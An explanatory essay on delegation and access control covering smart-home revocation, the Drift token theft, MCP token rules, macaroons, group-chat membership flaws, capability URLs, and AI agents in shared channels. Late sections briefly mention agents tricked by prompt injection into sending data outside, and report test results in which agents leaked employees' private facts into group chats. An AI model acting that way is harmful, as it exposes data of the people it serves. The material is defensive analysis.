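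Some vendors have added Matter, an industry standard for smart homes, alongside their own sharing systems. The vendor's system keeps its access list in the cloud, while Matter keeps one on the device. Fang and colleagues found that a guest invited through one vendor's app could also get onto the device's list. When the owner removed the guest in the app, the cloud deleted its entry but the device kept its own, so the guest could still operate the device. To find this, the researchers had to model the vendor's protocols and Matter together. Fourteen vendors and the organisation that manages Matter acknowledged the flaws the study reported and are releasing patches.

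The promise that removing a guest ends the guest's access applies to every list the guest might be on. The app could keep that promise as long as it had only one list.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a company that sells software for sales teams. Businesses connected it to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

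From 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. A week later, Google found that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's e-mail integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The thieves could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift.

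Salesloft traced the theft to its account on GitHub, a site for storing program code, which the thieves had accessed between March and June, SecurityWeek reported. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens, according to a company statement quoted by CyberScoop. Salesloft did not explain how the thieves got into the GitHub account.

This was ordinary token theft. Salesforce accepted valid tokens, as it should, and Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in its core platform. The failure was that Salesloft did not keep the tokens secret. Those tokens gave access to hundreds of companies' data, so one break-in at a supplier exposed them all.

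Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, and that they searched the exported data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its own stolen data and found 104 tokens for its services. The data came from support cases, which could include tokens and passwords that customers had shared while asking for help. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all. A customer who pasted a token into a support case was trusting Cloudflare's support staff, but the token also completed a path from Drift to Salesforce to the support case to the customer's account. A closure computed only from the official permissions would have missed this path, because the last step depends on what the customer typed into the support case.

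### Tokens for one recipient

One fix is to include in each token the name of the service that should accept it. The standards call this service the token's "audience", but "recipient" is clearer here because "audience" could suggest anyone who can read a message.

Suppose Alice's agent uses a calendar server and a notes server run by a stranger. If the calendar server accepts any token issued in Alice's name, the stranger can take the token the agent sent to the notes server and use it to read her calendar. With recipient binding, the calendar server refuses a token issued for the notes server.

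This takes cooperation from three parties. The agent's software must specify which server it wants a token for, the authorization server (which issues tokens) must record that in the token, and the receiving server must check it. MCP's initial design had no authentication. Its June 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), required the agent's software to name the server in every token request. The current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), also require servers to reject any token not issued for them. But the protocol can't guarantee that the authorization server will do its part, and its maintainers note that the benefit comes only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability".

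Recipient binding would not have stopped the Facebook or Drift thefts, because the thieves used each token at the service it was meant for. The remedy is to bind the token to its sender as well. The sender must prove with each request that it holds a private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. This helps only if the thief can't copy the key too, and someone who has broken into the system that stores the tokens may well find the keys there.

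### Why an MCP server may not pass a token on

An MCP server often sits in front of another service. A calendar server, for example, takes requests from Alice's agent and turns them into requests to the company that stores her calendar. The simplest way to build one is to take whatever token the agent sends and forward it to the calendar company. This is called token passthrough, and the MCP specification forbids it.

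The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several problems with token passthrough. The MCP server has to accept a token that was not issued for it, which gives up recipient binding. Anyone who has the token can also send requests directly to the calendar company, bypassing the MCP server's controls, such as rate limits. The company's logs may also show requests as coming from someone other than the MCP server that sent them.

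Another reason is that the calendar company may assume the MCP server has already checked the token, while the MCP server leaves the check to the company. Either assumption would be harmless if the other party checked the token, but together they mean that nobody does.

The specification therefore requires two tokens. One lets Alice's agent use the MCP server. The other, which the calendar company's authorization server issues separately, lets the MCP server use Alice's calendar. Each service can then check a token meant for it, and a thief who steals the first token can't use it at the calendar company.

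The ban makes each token's meaning clear, but it may leave an MCP server with many users holding a calendar token for each of them, much as Drift held tokens for its customers. The ban does not protect the place where those tokens are stored. The server also has to match each incoming request to the right user's token, or it becomes a confused deputy.

The same guidance describes another failure, in which three conveniences combine to skip a consent screen:

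- The MCP server uses one fixed identity with the outside company, whichever agent it is working for.
- New agents can register with the MCP server automatically.
- The outside company remembers that a user has approved the MCP server and doesn't ask again.

Together they can let an agent that Alice has never approved benefit from the approval she gave while using a different agent. The outside company sees only the MCP server, which Alice did approve. The MCP server can fix this by getting her consent separately for each agent before it contacts the company.

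Another rule addresses the mistake behind the SmartThings device IDs. An MCP server may issue an identifier for something like a shopping cart and receive it back in later requests, but it must not treat possession of that identifier as proof of who is asking. The guidance recommends storing each identifier with the authenticated user and refusing it from anyone else. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July 2026 revision as turning lessons from earlier failures into firm requirements. However, a user who connects a server still has to trust that its developers followed those requirements.

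### Recording the user and the agent

Many agents use their user's token, so a service can't tell whether a request comes from Alice or from her agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, calls this impersonation and argues for replacing it with explicit delegation, in which the agent proves that it is acting for Alice and the service can still tell the two apart.

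An OAuth standard from 2020 called token exchange, or RFC 8693, provides a way to do this. The agent sends the authorization server Alice's token and a token of its own. If the server's policy allows it, the agent gets back a new token that names Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the agent then gives part of the job to a sub-agent, a second exchange can produce a token with this content:

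- **Subject:** Alice
- **Current actor:** the sub-agent
- **Earlier actor:** the agent
- **Recipient:** the document service
- **Permission:** read documents

The document service can now apply rules that depend on the actor, such as allowing Alice to delete files but not software acting for her. An administrator can block one agent without locking Alice out, and an investigator can later see which program did what.

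Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat the record of earlier actors only as information. A service that follows this rule can't refuse a request because an untrusted agent appears earlier in the chain. The standard also doesn't require the new token to have fewer permissions than the old one, since that depends on the authorization server's policy. If a prompt injection misleads the sub-agent, the token will correctly record that the sub-agent read the document for Alice, even though a stranger asked for it.

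### Tokens that can only get narrower

In 2014, Google researchers and their collaborators introduced macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further by adding conditions. The holder doesn't need to contact the service that issued the token, and later holders can't remove the conditions.

Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a key and some text into a short code. Anyone with the key can easily compute the code, but it is practically impossible to recover the key from the code. Suppose Alice wants her agent to prepare a travel budget, and the agent uses a sub-agent to read one file.

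1. The document service has a secret key K. It labels Alice's grant "grant 17", computes s0 = H(K, "grant 17"), and gives the label and s0 to Alice's app. This token carries all of her permissions.
2. Alice's app adds the condition "read only" and computes s1 = H(s0, "read only"). It then adds "budget folder only" and computes s2 = H(s1, "budget folder only"). The agent receives the label, both conditions and s2, but not s0 or s1.
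3. The agent adds "travel file only" and "before 15:00", which gives s3 and then s4 in the same way. The sub-agent receives the label, all four conditions and s4.
4. The sub-agent sends all this to the document service with its request. The service starts from K, recomputes each code in turn, and checks that it ends up with s4. It then checks that the request meets all four conditions.

To work after 15:00, the sub-agent has to present a token without the last condition. That token needs the code s3, which the sub-agent never received and can't calculate from s4. Deleting or changing an earlier condition fails too, because the service would then compute a different final code.

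Let P be the set of requests that Alice may make, and let C1 to C4 be the sets of requests that satisfy each condition. The sub-agent's token allows only the requests in P ∩ C1 ∩ C2 ∩ C3 ∩ C4. Each new condition either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged, so no later holder of the token can use it to make a request that Alice could not.

This guarantee applies to one token at a time, so it doesn't stop an agent from using two narrow tokens together to produce a forbidden result. Narrowing is also optional, since the agent can hand the sub-agent its own token instead. And the service must be able to check the conditions. The document service can easily check "travel file only", but it cannot check whether a request serves Alice's purpose.

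A macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its conditions. Narrow tokens would have reduced the damage in the Drift case but would not have prevented the theft. How much depends on which records Drift needed. For example, if a customer's Drift integration didn't need support cases, a token that excluded them would have kept the thieves from reading any credentials in those cases.

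### What agent identity still lacks

South argues that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent operates inside one organisation while its user is present. They may fall short when agents cross between organisations, run for long periods on their own, or act for several people at once. Agents that start sub-agents create chains of permission "without clear scope attenuation mechanisms". Macaroons have provided a technique for attenuation for over a decade. It is harder to get different companies to accept the same kind of token and agree on what its conditions mean.

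Revoking access down a chain is even harder. Under token exchange, the new token doesn't depend on the old one, so cancelling Alice's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens derived from it. The standard leaves it to implementers to decide whether to link them.

Short token lifetimes help, and the MCP specification recommends them, but a chain of agents can extend access past a single lifetime. Suppose every token lasts an hour, and any holder can exchange its token for a fresh one for the next agent. Alice cancels her agent's token at noon. A sub-agent that got its token just before noon can work until almost one o'clock, and just before its token expires, it can get another sub-agent a new one-hour token. With three sub-agents in a row, access can continue until almost three. If no token can outlive the one it came from, all access ends by one o'clock, however long the chain.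 Macaroons have this property whenever a holder adds an expiry time, because later holders can't remove it.

To stop access immediately, a service must check that access is still allowed each time someone uses a token. In the macaroon example, the document service could cancel grant 17, but that would also cut off Alice's own app. To cut off only the agent and everything below it, the app would have needed to add a condition such as "only while Alice's agent is approved", which the service would check on every request. This works at one service, but if the sub-agent has already used its access to get a token from another company, that company must make the same check or receive notice of the cancellation. The smart-home guest kept access because the device had its own list and never received an instruction to delete the guest's entry.

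Short token lifetimes are awkward for long tasks. An agent that works overnight needs a refresh token, a longer-lasting token used to get new access tokens, and this too has to stop working when the user withdraws permission. The agent may also find partway through that it needs more access. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP clarifies that the agent's software should keep the permissions it has already requested when it asks for additional ones. This spares the user from approving the same permissions again, but it means an agent's permissions can grow throughout a task. By the time Alice approves a fifth request, the agent may have a combination of permissions that it lacked after the first, and the fifth consent screen may not make this obvious.

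Adding consent screens is unlikely to solve the problem. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply and warns that people will approve them by reflex. The alternative is to approve broad permissions in advance, which conflicts with giving an agent only the access its task requires.

Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, so they don't need a separate token for each service. If Alice lets such an agent use a browser in which she is already logged in, it works through her session, with whatever permissions the website gives her. There is then no delegated token that could be narrowed to limit the agent's permissions, or that could record that an agent is acting for her.

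## Who can read a group chat or a shared link?

When Alice wants to limit who reads something, she posts it in a group chat or sends a link to people she has chosen. Either way, she relies on one feature to keep other people out, while another determines who can read it. Encryption protects a group's messages, but the member list determines who can decrypt them. A link's long random string makes it hard to guess, but any program that handles the link can pass it on.

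### Encryption needs a member list

Messengers such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's phone locks each message and only the recipients' devices can unlock it. The company's server relays the messages but can't read them. When Alice writes only to Bob, this largely determines who can read the message, provided she has Bob's real key. In a group, Alice's phone also needs a list of people to encrypt for, and must update it when someone joins. Anyone who can change the list can read what Alice writes next, however good the encryption is.

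To save work in large groups, WhatsApp has each member's phone choose a "sender key" for that member's messages. The phone sends this key to every other member over encrypted two-person channels. It then encrypts each message only once, and the server distributes the copies. When an administrator adds Tom, every phone in the group has to send Tom its key. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Attack of the Week* that only the administrator clicks anything. The other phones send their keys automatically when they receive an announcement that Tom has joined, so the group's privacy depends on whether they can recognise a false announcement.

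### The 2018 study of three messengers

*More is Less* (Rösler, Mainka and Schwenk, 2018) examined group chats in WhatsApp, Signal and Threema, a Swiss messenger, and found that they often fell short of a secure group. The full version of the paper, reprinted in Rösler's *On the End-to-End Security of Group Chats in Instant Messaging Protocols* (2018), compares a secure group to people talking in a closed room. Everyone inside hears what is said and knows who said it, nobody outside can listen or speak, and only invited people can enter.

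The paper turns each part of this picture into a definition. The door becomes "additive closeness", which means that a member's app adds a new person to the group only if an administrator asked to add that person. The researchers required this to hold even if someone malicious controlled the server, since end-to-end encryption is supposed to protect users from a malicious server.

WhatsApp did not meet the definition. An administrator who wanted to add Tom sent a request to WhatsApp's server, which checked that the request came from an administrator and then notified the members' phones. No administrator signed these notices, so a phone could not tell a genuine notice from one the server had made up. Anyone who controlled the server could therefore add a reader, and the phones would send that reader their keys. The researchers had no access to WhatsApp's servers, so they inferred this attack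 from the traffic they observed and did not carry it out in full.

Signal left group membership to the members' apps rather than its server. Any member could add people by sending the others an encrypted message containing the group's ID, a random 128-bit number. The receiving app verified who had sent the message, but not whether the sender belonged to the group. The ID therefore worked as a bearer token, letting anyone who had it add people. The flaw was hard to exploit because the number was impractical to guess and members' apps sent it only in encrypted form, so even the server never saw it. An attacker would have to be a former member or have got the ID from a member's device. Green considers this protection lucky, since the app had no reason to accept such messages from non-members.

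In slides for a conference talk, *On the End-to-End Security of Group Chats*, Rösler, Mainka and Schwenk (2018) compared WhatsApp's method of controlling group membership to a guest list and Signal's to a ticket. WhatsApp's list failed because the wrong party could write on it, while Signal's ticket never changed, so a former member could use it to rejoin.

WhatsApp groups also lacked a protection that two-person chats had. In a two-person chat, the Signal protocol keeps creating fresh keys from new secrets, so a thief who copies a phone's keys once soon loses access. WhatsApp used that protocol to deliver its sender keys for groups, but phones replaced those keys only when someone left the group, as Rösler and colleagues describe. Until then, a thief who had copied them could keep reading. The two-person protocol worked as designed, but its protection didn't extend to the longer-lasting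 keys it delivered.

### Would anyone notice a new member?

The companies replied that nobody could join a group unseen. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, said WhatsApp notifies members when someone joins and gives them several ways to check who is in the group, according to Silicon UK's *Facebook Dismisses Claim WhatsApp Chat Groups Can Be Infiltrated*. Threatpost reported that Moxie Marlinspike, who developed the Signal protocol, argued that everyone would see the new member and that an attacker could not suppress the notice.

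They had a point, because the message that makes a phone share its key with a newcomer also makes it display the notice, so an attacker can't easily get the key without triggering the notice. Rösler and colleagues accept that joining leaves a trace, but add that a malicious server could delay and reorder messages to make it less conspicuous.

But this reply weakens the promise from only an administrator being able to add a reader to members being able to find out that someone added one. That depends on members reading the notice and recognising that the new person doesn't belong. Green thinks such notices are easy to miss, and in a group of 200 people, which WhatsApp already allowed, few members would know every name.

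The proposed repairs were for Signal's app to ignore group messages from people outside the group, and for WhatsApp's administrators to sign membership changes. Signal's developers declined the fix because they were already building a new group system. WhatsApp's signatures would have to work with invitation links, which let someone join when no administrator is there to sign. One solution is to put a secret in the link that members' phones can check but the server never receives.

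Threema had a different flaw that let a malicious server resend an old membership message to bring back someone the administrator had removed. Threema fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

### Membership control since 2018

The group system Signal introduced in late 2020 hides the member list from Signal's own servers, according to *Send and Pretend* (Gegenhuber, Grefner and colleagues, 2026).

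WhatsApp changed less. *Formal Analysis of Multi-Device Group Messaging in WhatsApp* (Albrecht, Dowling and Jones, 2025) reconstructs the group protocol from the app and proves which guarantees it provides. They do not include control over membership. King's College London's *WhatsApp still vulnerable to security flaws discovered almost a decade ago* reports that the researchers confirmed the earlier finding that someone who takes over WhatsApp's servers can still add a spy to a group. It also reports that Telegram and Matrix have the same weakness, but Signal does not.

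Cryptographic control over the member list can't stop an authorised person from adding the wrong reader. In March 2025, a journalist revealed that someone had mistakenly added him to a Signal group where senior US officials were discussing war plans. Additive closeness still held, because the member who added him had the right to add people.

A member list also shows people rather than the devices that receive their messages. Users can link a laptop or tablet to their account, and it then receives messages too. German police have used this feature to read WhatsApp and Signal messages without breaking the encryption (Corvin, 2026, *German police read WhatsApp messages without cracking encryption*). Software on a member's phone can also read messages without appearing on the list. In November 2026, Signal began blocking AI assistants from taking screenshots of private chats (Pogorelec, 2026,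 *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*).

### Different messages for different members

Rösler and colleagues assumed that group members would follow the protocol. Gegenhuber and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that in WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and Threema, a member with modified software could show different content to different people in the same chat. The apps gave the recipients no effective warning.

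Transcript consistency fails here. In its weakest form, this property requires all honest members to eventually accept the same set of messages. Stronger forms also require them to agree on some or all of the message order.

iMessage and Threema lack this property because they send group messages over two-person channels. A message to a group of five is really four private messages that the recipients' apps display as part of a shared conversation. Encryption protects each of the four, but nothing ensures that they match.

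Sender keys should help ensure that everyone in a group sees the same message, since they all receive the same encrypted copy. But in WhatsApp and Signal, a phone that can't decrypt a message, for example because it has lost its keys, can request another copy, which the sender's phone sends over the two-person channel. Nobody checks that the second copy matches the first. This recovery feature makes delivery more reliable, but it removes the guarantee that broadcasting could have provided.

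It is less clear whether the messengers broke a promise. Signal told the researchers that transcript consistency is not currently one of its explicit security goals, and a dishonest member could always tell two people different things in private. Polls make Signal's position harder to defend, because a poll's result means little unless everyone answered the same question. WhatsApp added polls in 2022, and iMessage and Signal followed in 2025. In Signal and Threema, a vote records only the chosen option's place in the list, so a vote for "option 2" counts for whatever the recipient's copy of the poll lists second.

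Gegenhuber and colleagues propose that apps accept group messages only when the server has sent them to the whole group. Under their proposal, apps would also tell all members about every request for another copy of a message, and warn that the replacement may differ from what others saw. If the server is honest and no decryption fails, everyone would then eventually have the same set of messages. They saw no failures during a short trial of normal use, but they don't know how many false warnings a billion users would get.

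WhatsApp's server could enforce the first rule because it has a list of who is in each group. Signal designed its server not to have that list, so each phone would have to check the recipients itself. Keeping membership private from Signal therefore makes it harder to guarantee that every member gets the same message.

None of the four companies has announced a general repair. Meta plans specific fixes, such as adding the poll's question to the data that protects votes. Threema will stop one voter from inflating the count. Apple plans no changes, while Signal said its ongoing redesign of groups may bring transcript consistency closer to its goals. A newer standard called Messaging Layer Security, or MLS, is designed to give all honest members the same view of who is in the group, but it leaves the consistency of messages to each app.

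### Links that carry permission

A shared link has no member list and gives access to anyone who has it. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, which Tennison edited for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, calls such a link a capability URL, though strictly it is a bearer token rather than a capability. Examples include links in password-reset emails, private calendar addresses and links to polls that people can answer without an account.

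These links are popular for good reasons. Bob doesn't need a login to open one. If Alice is arranging a meeting with another company, she can send a link to one person there and let that person forward it to the right colleagues. But many ordinary features can also spread a link without anyone meaning to share it:

| Feature | How it can spread the link |
|---|---|
| Address bar | Onlookers can read or copy the address, for instance during a presentation |
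| Browser history | The browser stores the address, and a sync service may copy it elsewhere |
| Server logs | The web server records the addresses that visitors request |
| Referrer header | The browser can tell the next site which page the visitor came from |
| Outside scripts | Code from other companies on the page can read its address |
| Link previews | A chat service may fetch the page to show its title and picture |
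| Link scanners | Security software may send the address to an outside service for checking |
| Search engines | A user may paste the address into a search box, or a crawler may find it elsewhere |

Each feature works correctly on its own. A browser cannot distinguish a secret web address from a public one, such as a newspaper's front page, so it handles both the same way.

The W3C guidance permits capability URLs but advises developers to consider the alternatives and to protect the links they do use. The secret part should have at least 120 bits of randomness, and links should expire where possible. Giving each recipient a different link lets the owner cancel one without cutting off the others. Pages should also explain what people who receive a link can do with it. For the longer term, the guidance suggests finding a way to mark an address as secret so that browsers and e-mail programs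 could protect it.

### Can a web address be a secret?

The main objection to these links is that nobody designed web addresses to hold secrets, and the W3C guidance traces their disadvantages to this. *Mashing with permission* (2008), however, proposes a form of capability URL called a web-key and argues that it is safer than the usual combination of a public address and a password.

One argument for web-keys is that they let a user delegate a single permission. Suppose Alice wants an outside service to read one folder of her mail. If her mail provider offers only a password, she has to give the service access to her whole account. With web-keys, each permission has its own web address, so she can send the service an address that only lets it read that folder.

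The other part is Hardy's argument about the compiler, applied to browsers. While Alice is logged in to her mail, her browser attaches proof of her login to every request it sends to the mail service. A malicious page can exploit this by making the browser send a request Alice never intended, such as one to forward her mail. The browser is then a confused deputy. If the request requires a secret address, the malicious page can't trigger it because it doesn't know the address.

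The paper also answers several worries about leaks. Guessing is impractical, because even with 64-bit secrets and a million valid links on a site, an attacker making a thousand guesses per second would need centuries to find one. Encrypted connections hide the address from intermediaries on the network, and a site's owner can remove secrets from the site's logs. A web-key keeps the secret out of referrer headers by putting it after a "#" in the address, since browsers omit that part from those headers. A script on the page then reads the secret and uses it to request the private content.

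Those arguments hold up well for the parts of the system that the site's developer controls, and they show that a password is a poor alternative when Alice wants to share only one thing. But the objection is right about what happens after she sends the link. Tennison notes that scripts from other companies can still read the part after the "#". The web-key paper acknowledges that some browsers sent complete addresses to phishing-detection services, and expresses hope that their makers will fix this.

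Since then, link scanning has spread beyond browsers. Security products check addresses in people's e-mail, and some of the services those products use publish the addresses they receive. Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* (2026) found private links in these public collections, including links to invoices and patients' medical documents. One collection listed 24,179 addresses under the domain that OneDrive uses for short links. It is unclear how many of them still worked or led to anything private, but their publication shows that an unguessable link can become public. Placing the secret after the "#" would not help if a scanner copied the whole link from an e-mail.

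Pulse Security recommends designing sites so that a leaked link is not enough to open a document. A site can require a login, or e-mail the recipient a short-lived code to enter before it displays the document. Asking for a code every time is annoying, so the company suggests letting the link work alone for perhaps ten days and requiring the code after that. A link that leaks during those ten days still exposes the document. Requiring a code also makes forwarding harder, because Bob's colleague can't receive a code sent to Bob.

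If a link works only once, a scanner that opens it to check it can use it up before the recipient gets there. Pulse Security therefore advises allowing a few visits, or showing a button that a person has to press before the page counts the visit.

### ChatGPT conversations in search results

The best-known recent case, which involved no leak of this kind, concerns ChatGPT's shared links. OpenAI let users create a public link to a conversation to send to someone. In 2025, the box that displayed the new link also offered an option labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller text that this allowed the conversation to appear in web searches. The option was off by default.

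Fast Company then found thousands of these conversations in Google's search results. They did not directly identify the users, but several contained details that could help someone work out who they were (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). OpenAI at first considered the label "sufficiently clear", but within days it removed the option and began working with search engines to remove the conversations from their results. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called the feature a short-lived experiment that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

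The software worked correctly, making a conversation searchable only if its owner had created a link and ticked the box. In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, Willison (2025) disagrees with the many commenters who blamed the users. To understand the option, users had to know that a page can be public yet hard to find, that search engines keep an index, and that ChatGPT could control whether a page went into it. They also had to realise that "web searches" meant other people's searches. Many people don't read such boxes closely, because they are trying to finish what they were doing.

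Willison adds that the option made little sense where it appeared. Someone sending a conversation to a friend rarely wants to share it with everyone who uses Google, so a user might reasonably conclude that the box meant something else.

Users misunderstood the option, but the design was mostly at fault. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so if only one in 100,000 ticked the box by mistake, that would be 7,000 people. OpenAI could not expect a label to keep mistakes below that rate. It could have offered one button for sending a link and a separate process for publishing, perhaps with a preview of the search result. However, some of the thousands of users may have wanted to publish, and nobody has reported how many.

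Better wording alone would probably not have been enough. Meta's AI app had a "Post to feed" button, and when Willison looked at it, the text beside it clearly said that anyone could see the post, though Meta may have improved the text by then. People had still posted embarrassing conversations without realising they were public.

OpenAI's cleanup was also limited because removing a shared page from search results doesn't disable its link. Even disabling the link doesn't delete copies that other people have already made.

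## What may an AI agent say in a room with several people?

An AI agent that answers questions in a group chat can fetch documents that most people in the chat do not have permission to open. In South's example, a company's finance chief has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent uses the finance chief's permissions, which include access to salary data. Some people in the channel are not allowed to see salaries, but they can read the agent's answers.

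*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) adds a junior analyst who asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent opens the budget spreadsheets and the executive salary schedules, and for each file the system confirms that the finance chief may read it. The agent then posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

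The agent resembles Hardy's compiler here, since it uses the finance chief's authority to serve the analyst. But if the finance chief asked the question, the answer would still reach the whole channel, even though the agent would have no more authority than its caller and so wouldn't be a confused deputy. This happens because the system checks who is opening each document but not who will read the answer.

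According to South's white paper, no popular protocol supports agents shared by a group. Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta, argues that four critical vulnerabilities from 2025 follow the same pattern. They are weak evidence for it because none involved an agent simply answering an ordinary question in a shared channel. In three, an attacker tricked an agent into sending data to an outside server, and in the fourth, the attacker impersonated a user.

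### The audience-intersection rule

Kolhe proposes that an agent should respond only with data that every member of the audience may see. Let R(p) be the set of documents that person p may read, and let the audience A consist of the people p1 to pn. The agent's answer may then draw only on the documents in

D(A) = R(p1) ∩ R(p2) ∩ … ∩ R(pn).

Suppose Alice is the finance chief, Bob manages personnel and Carol is an analyst:

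| Document | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget summary | yes | yes | yes |
| Salary list | yes | yes | no |
| Board minutes | yes | no | no |
| Sales forecast | yes | no | yes |
| Sick-leave records | no | yes | no |

When Alice is alone with the agent, it can use four documents. If Bob joins, it can use only the budget summary and the salary list. If Carol joins too, it can use only the budget summary, so it can tell them the total spent on pay but not what anyone earns.

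Kolhe would apply the rule before the agent retrieves anything. An authorization service works out which documents everyone in the room may read and gives the agent a token that opens only those, so the salary list never reaches the model. The alternative is to let the agent read everything and filter its answer afterwards. The filter then has to recognise a salary however the model phrases it, and a visible refusal may reveal that a restricted document exists.

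The rule also holds under one kind of composition, in which one person combines answers from several channels. Suppose Carol belongs to ten channels with agents in them. She is in the audience in each one, so every answer she reads comes only from documents in R(Carol). However she combines the answers, she learns nothing she couldn't have worked out from documents she may already open. In noninterference terms, changing the salary list never changes what the agents tell her.

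That doesn't protect every salary. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, notes that people can combine several permitted views to reveal protected information. If Carol may read the payroll totals from before and after one person joined the company, she can subtract one from the other to find that person's salary. The agent only does the subtraction for her, so the fix belongs in the access lists. Kolhe likewise warns that the rule gives wrong answers when the underlying permissions are wrong.

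### Large rooms and late arrivals

Adding a person to the room can only shrink D(A), and in a large room D(A) may be almost empty. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of being allowed to read a given document, independently of the others. The probability that everyone in a 20-person channel is allowed to read it is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. For 100 people it is 0.6%. Real permissions aren't independent, because people on the same team can mostly open the same files, so the probability would be much higher in a team's own channel. But a single guest from another company limits the agent to whatever that guest may read.

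People who join later cause a different problem. On Monday, Alice and Bob discuss salaries with the agent in a private channel, which the rule allows. On Tuesday they add Carol, and the chat service shows her the channel's history. The agent computed the overlap correctly for Alice and Bob, but it didn't account for Carol, who can now read the answer.

The chat service could hide all earlier messages from new members, though they often need that history to catch up. It could instead record which documents each answer drew on and hide only the answers that a newcomer may not see. The agent would then have to report its sources to the chat service, and people may already have quoted a hidden answer in their own messages. The strictest option is to compute the overlap in permissions among everyone who could ever join, which in an open channel might be the whole company.

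### Private answers, releases and room accounts

When the overlap is too small, the agent could answer each person in a private message. Carol would get an answer based on R(Carol), and Alice one based on R(Alice). The agent has to switch to each recipient's permissions, because a private reply to Carol that uses Alice's token would still leak. The group also loses a shared answer, so Alice and Carol may receive different figures for the same question and not know why.

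The agent could also ask someone to release the information. Security researchers call this declassification, a deliberate, authorised exception that lets restricted data go further than its rule allows. The agent might draft "average pay rose by 3%" and ask Alice privately whether it may post it. This lets the agent share a harmless average from a restricted list, which a rule about whole documents couldn't allow. But somebody has to wait for Alice, and if she gets many such requests, she may approve them by reflex. She may also be the wrong person to ask, since being allowed to read the salary list doesn't mean she is allowed to publish from it. Her approval also covers only the people in the channel that day, so it would need to lapse or be reviewed when someone joins.

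The third option is to give the agent an account for the room, separate from any member's. An administrator chooses which documents the account can open, and anyone checking it can see the whole list. The account needs upkeep, and whoever adds Carol to the channel also lets her get at everything the account can open by asking the agent questions. If Bob manages the member list but has no right to share the sales forecast, he can still share it by adding people. A room account therefore works only if the people who control the member list also have authority over the documents.

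### What the agent remembers

In the argument about Carol's ten channels, documents were the agent's only source, but many agents also keep notes from earlier conversations. If Alice tells her agent privately that she is having surgery in March, and a colleague later asks the agent in a group chat whether Alice can lead a project that month, no access list covers the answer.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 562 artificial workplace chats, set in 11 groups of 20 people. The agent speaks for one employee and has notes from that person's earlier conversations. The notes mix a private fact, such as a health condition, with practical constraints, such as a need to avoid extra work. At the end of the chat, a colleague asks a legitimate question. A good answer uses the constraints without revealing the private fact behind them.

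Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 gave away the private fact in 49% of the chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. Five smaller open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families gave it away in 58% to 69%. Another language model judged the answers. The researchers applied a strict standard, counting every disclosure as a leak, because nobody in the chats had said what the employee was willing to share.

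They also compared group chats with one-to-one conversations, this time telling the model who should not receive the sensitive information. Six of the seven models leaked more in the group. GPT-5.5's leak rate rose from 14% to 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 10% to 23%. The strictest privacy instructions reduced leaks in the main test to about 9% for both models, but the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66% for GPT-5.5 and from 75% to 66% for Gemini.

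The models' answers to follow-up questions suggested why they leaked information. The Llama models often misidentified who was in the conversation. The two strongest models mostly got this right, but many of their leaks occurred alongside a wrong answer about what was appropriate for the whole group. Many others occurred even though the model answered every follow-up question correctly.

Withholding the notes altogether would stop these leaks, but the agent would then agree to extra work on Alice's behalf. It would be better to store "no extra work in March" and the reason for it as separate notes with different readers. Software outside the model should keep the list of readers, because a model that summarises its notes may drop any warning written in the text. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found this pattern in the summaries agents hand to one another, which keep the facts but drop the rules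 on sharing them. A note that combines several sources would be readable only by people who may read all of them. The audience-intersection rule can then apply to notes as it does to any other document.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys privacy controls for agents and finds none that meets the obligation to delete or revoke data an agent has already written to memory. If Bob loses his right to read the salary list, the agent may still hold a note it made from the list while he could read it.

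Information also moves from the group into one member's private store. Leonardo Borges built a personal agent called Liv and used it in WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months. In one group, a friend asked why Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Nobody had told the friend that the photo was now in another member's memory store, which she could not inspect. An access list that Borges controls does not protect her from him. Borges and Gill (2026) conclude in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to let it process what people post. Their evidence is one person's experience and twelve interviews, but the point about storage follows from how the agent worked.

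### Asking the model to keep a secret

Telling a model what to keep secret is much easier than controlling everything it receives, so it matters how well models follow such instructions. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) tested six models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on 20 artificial meeting transcripts.

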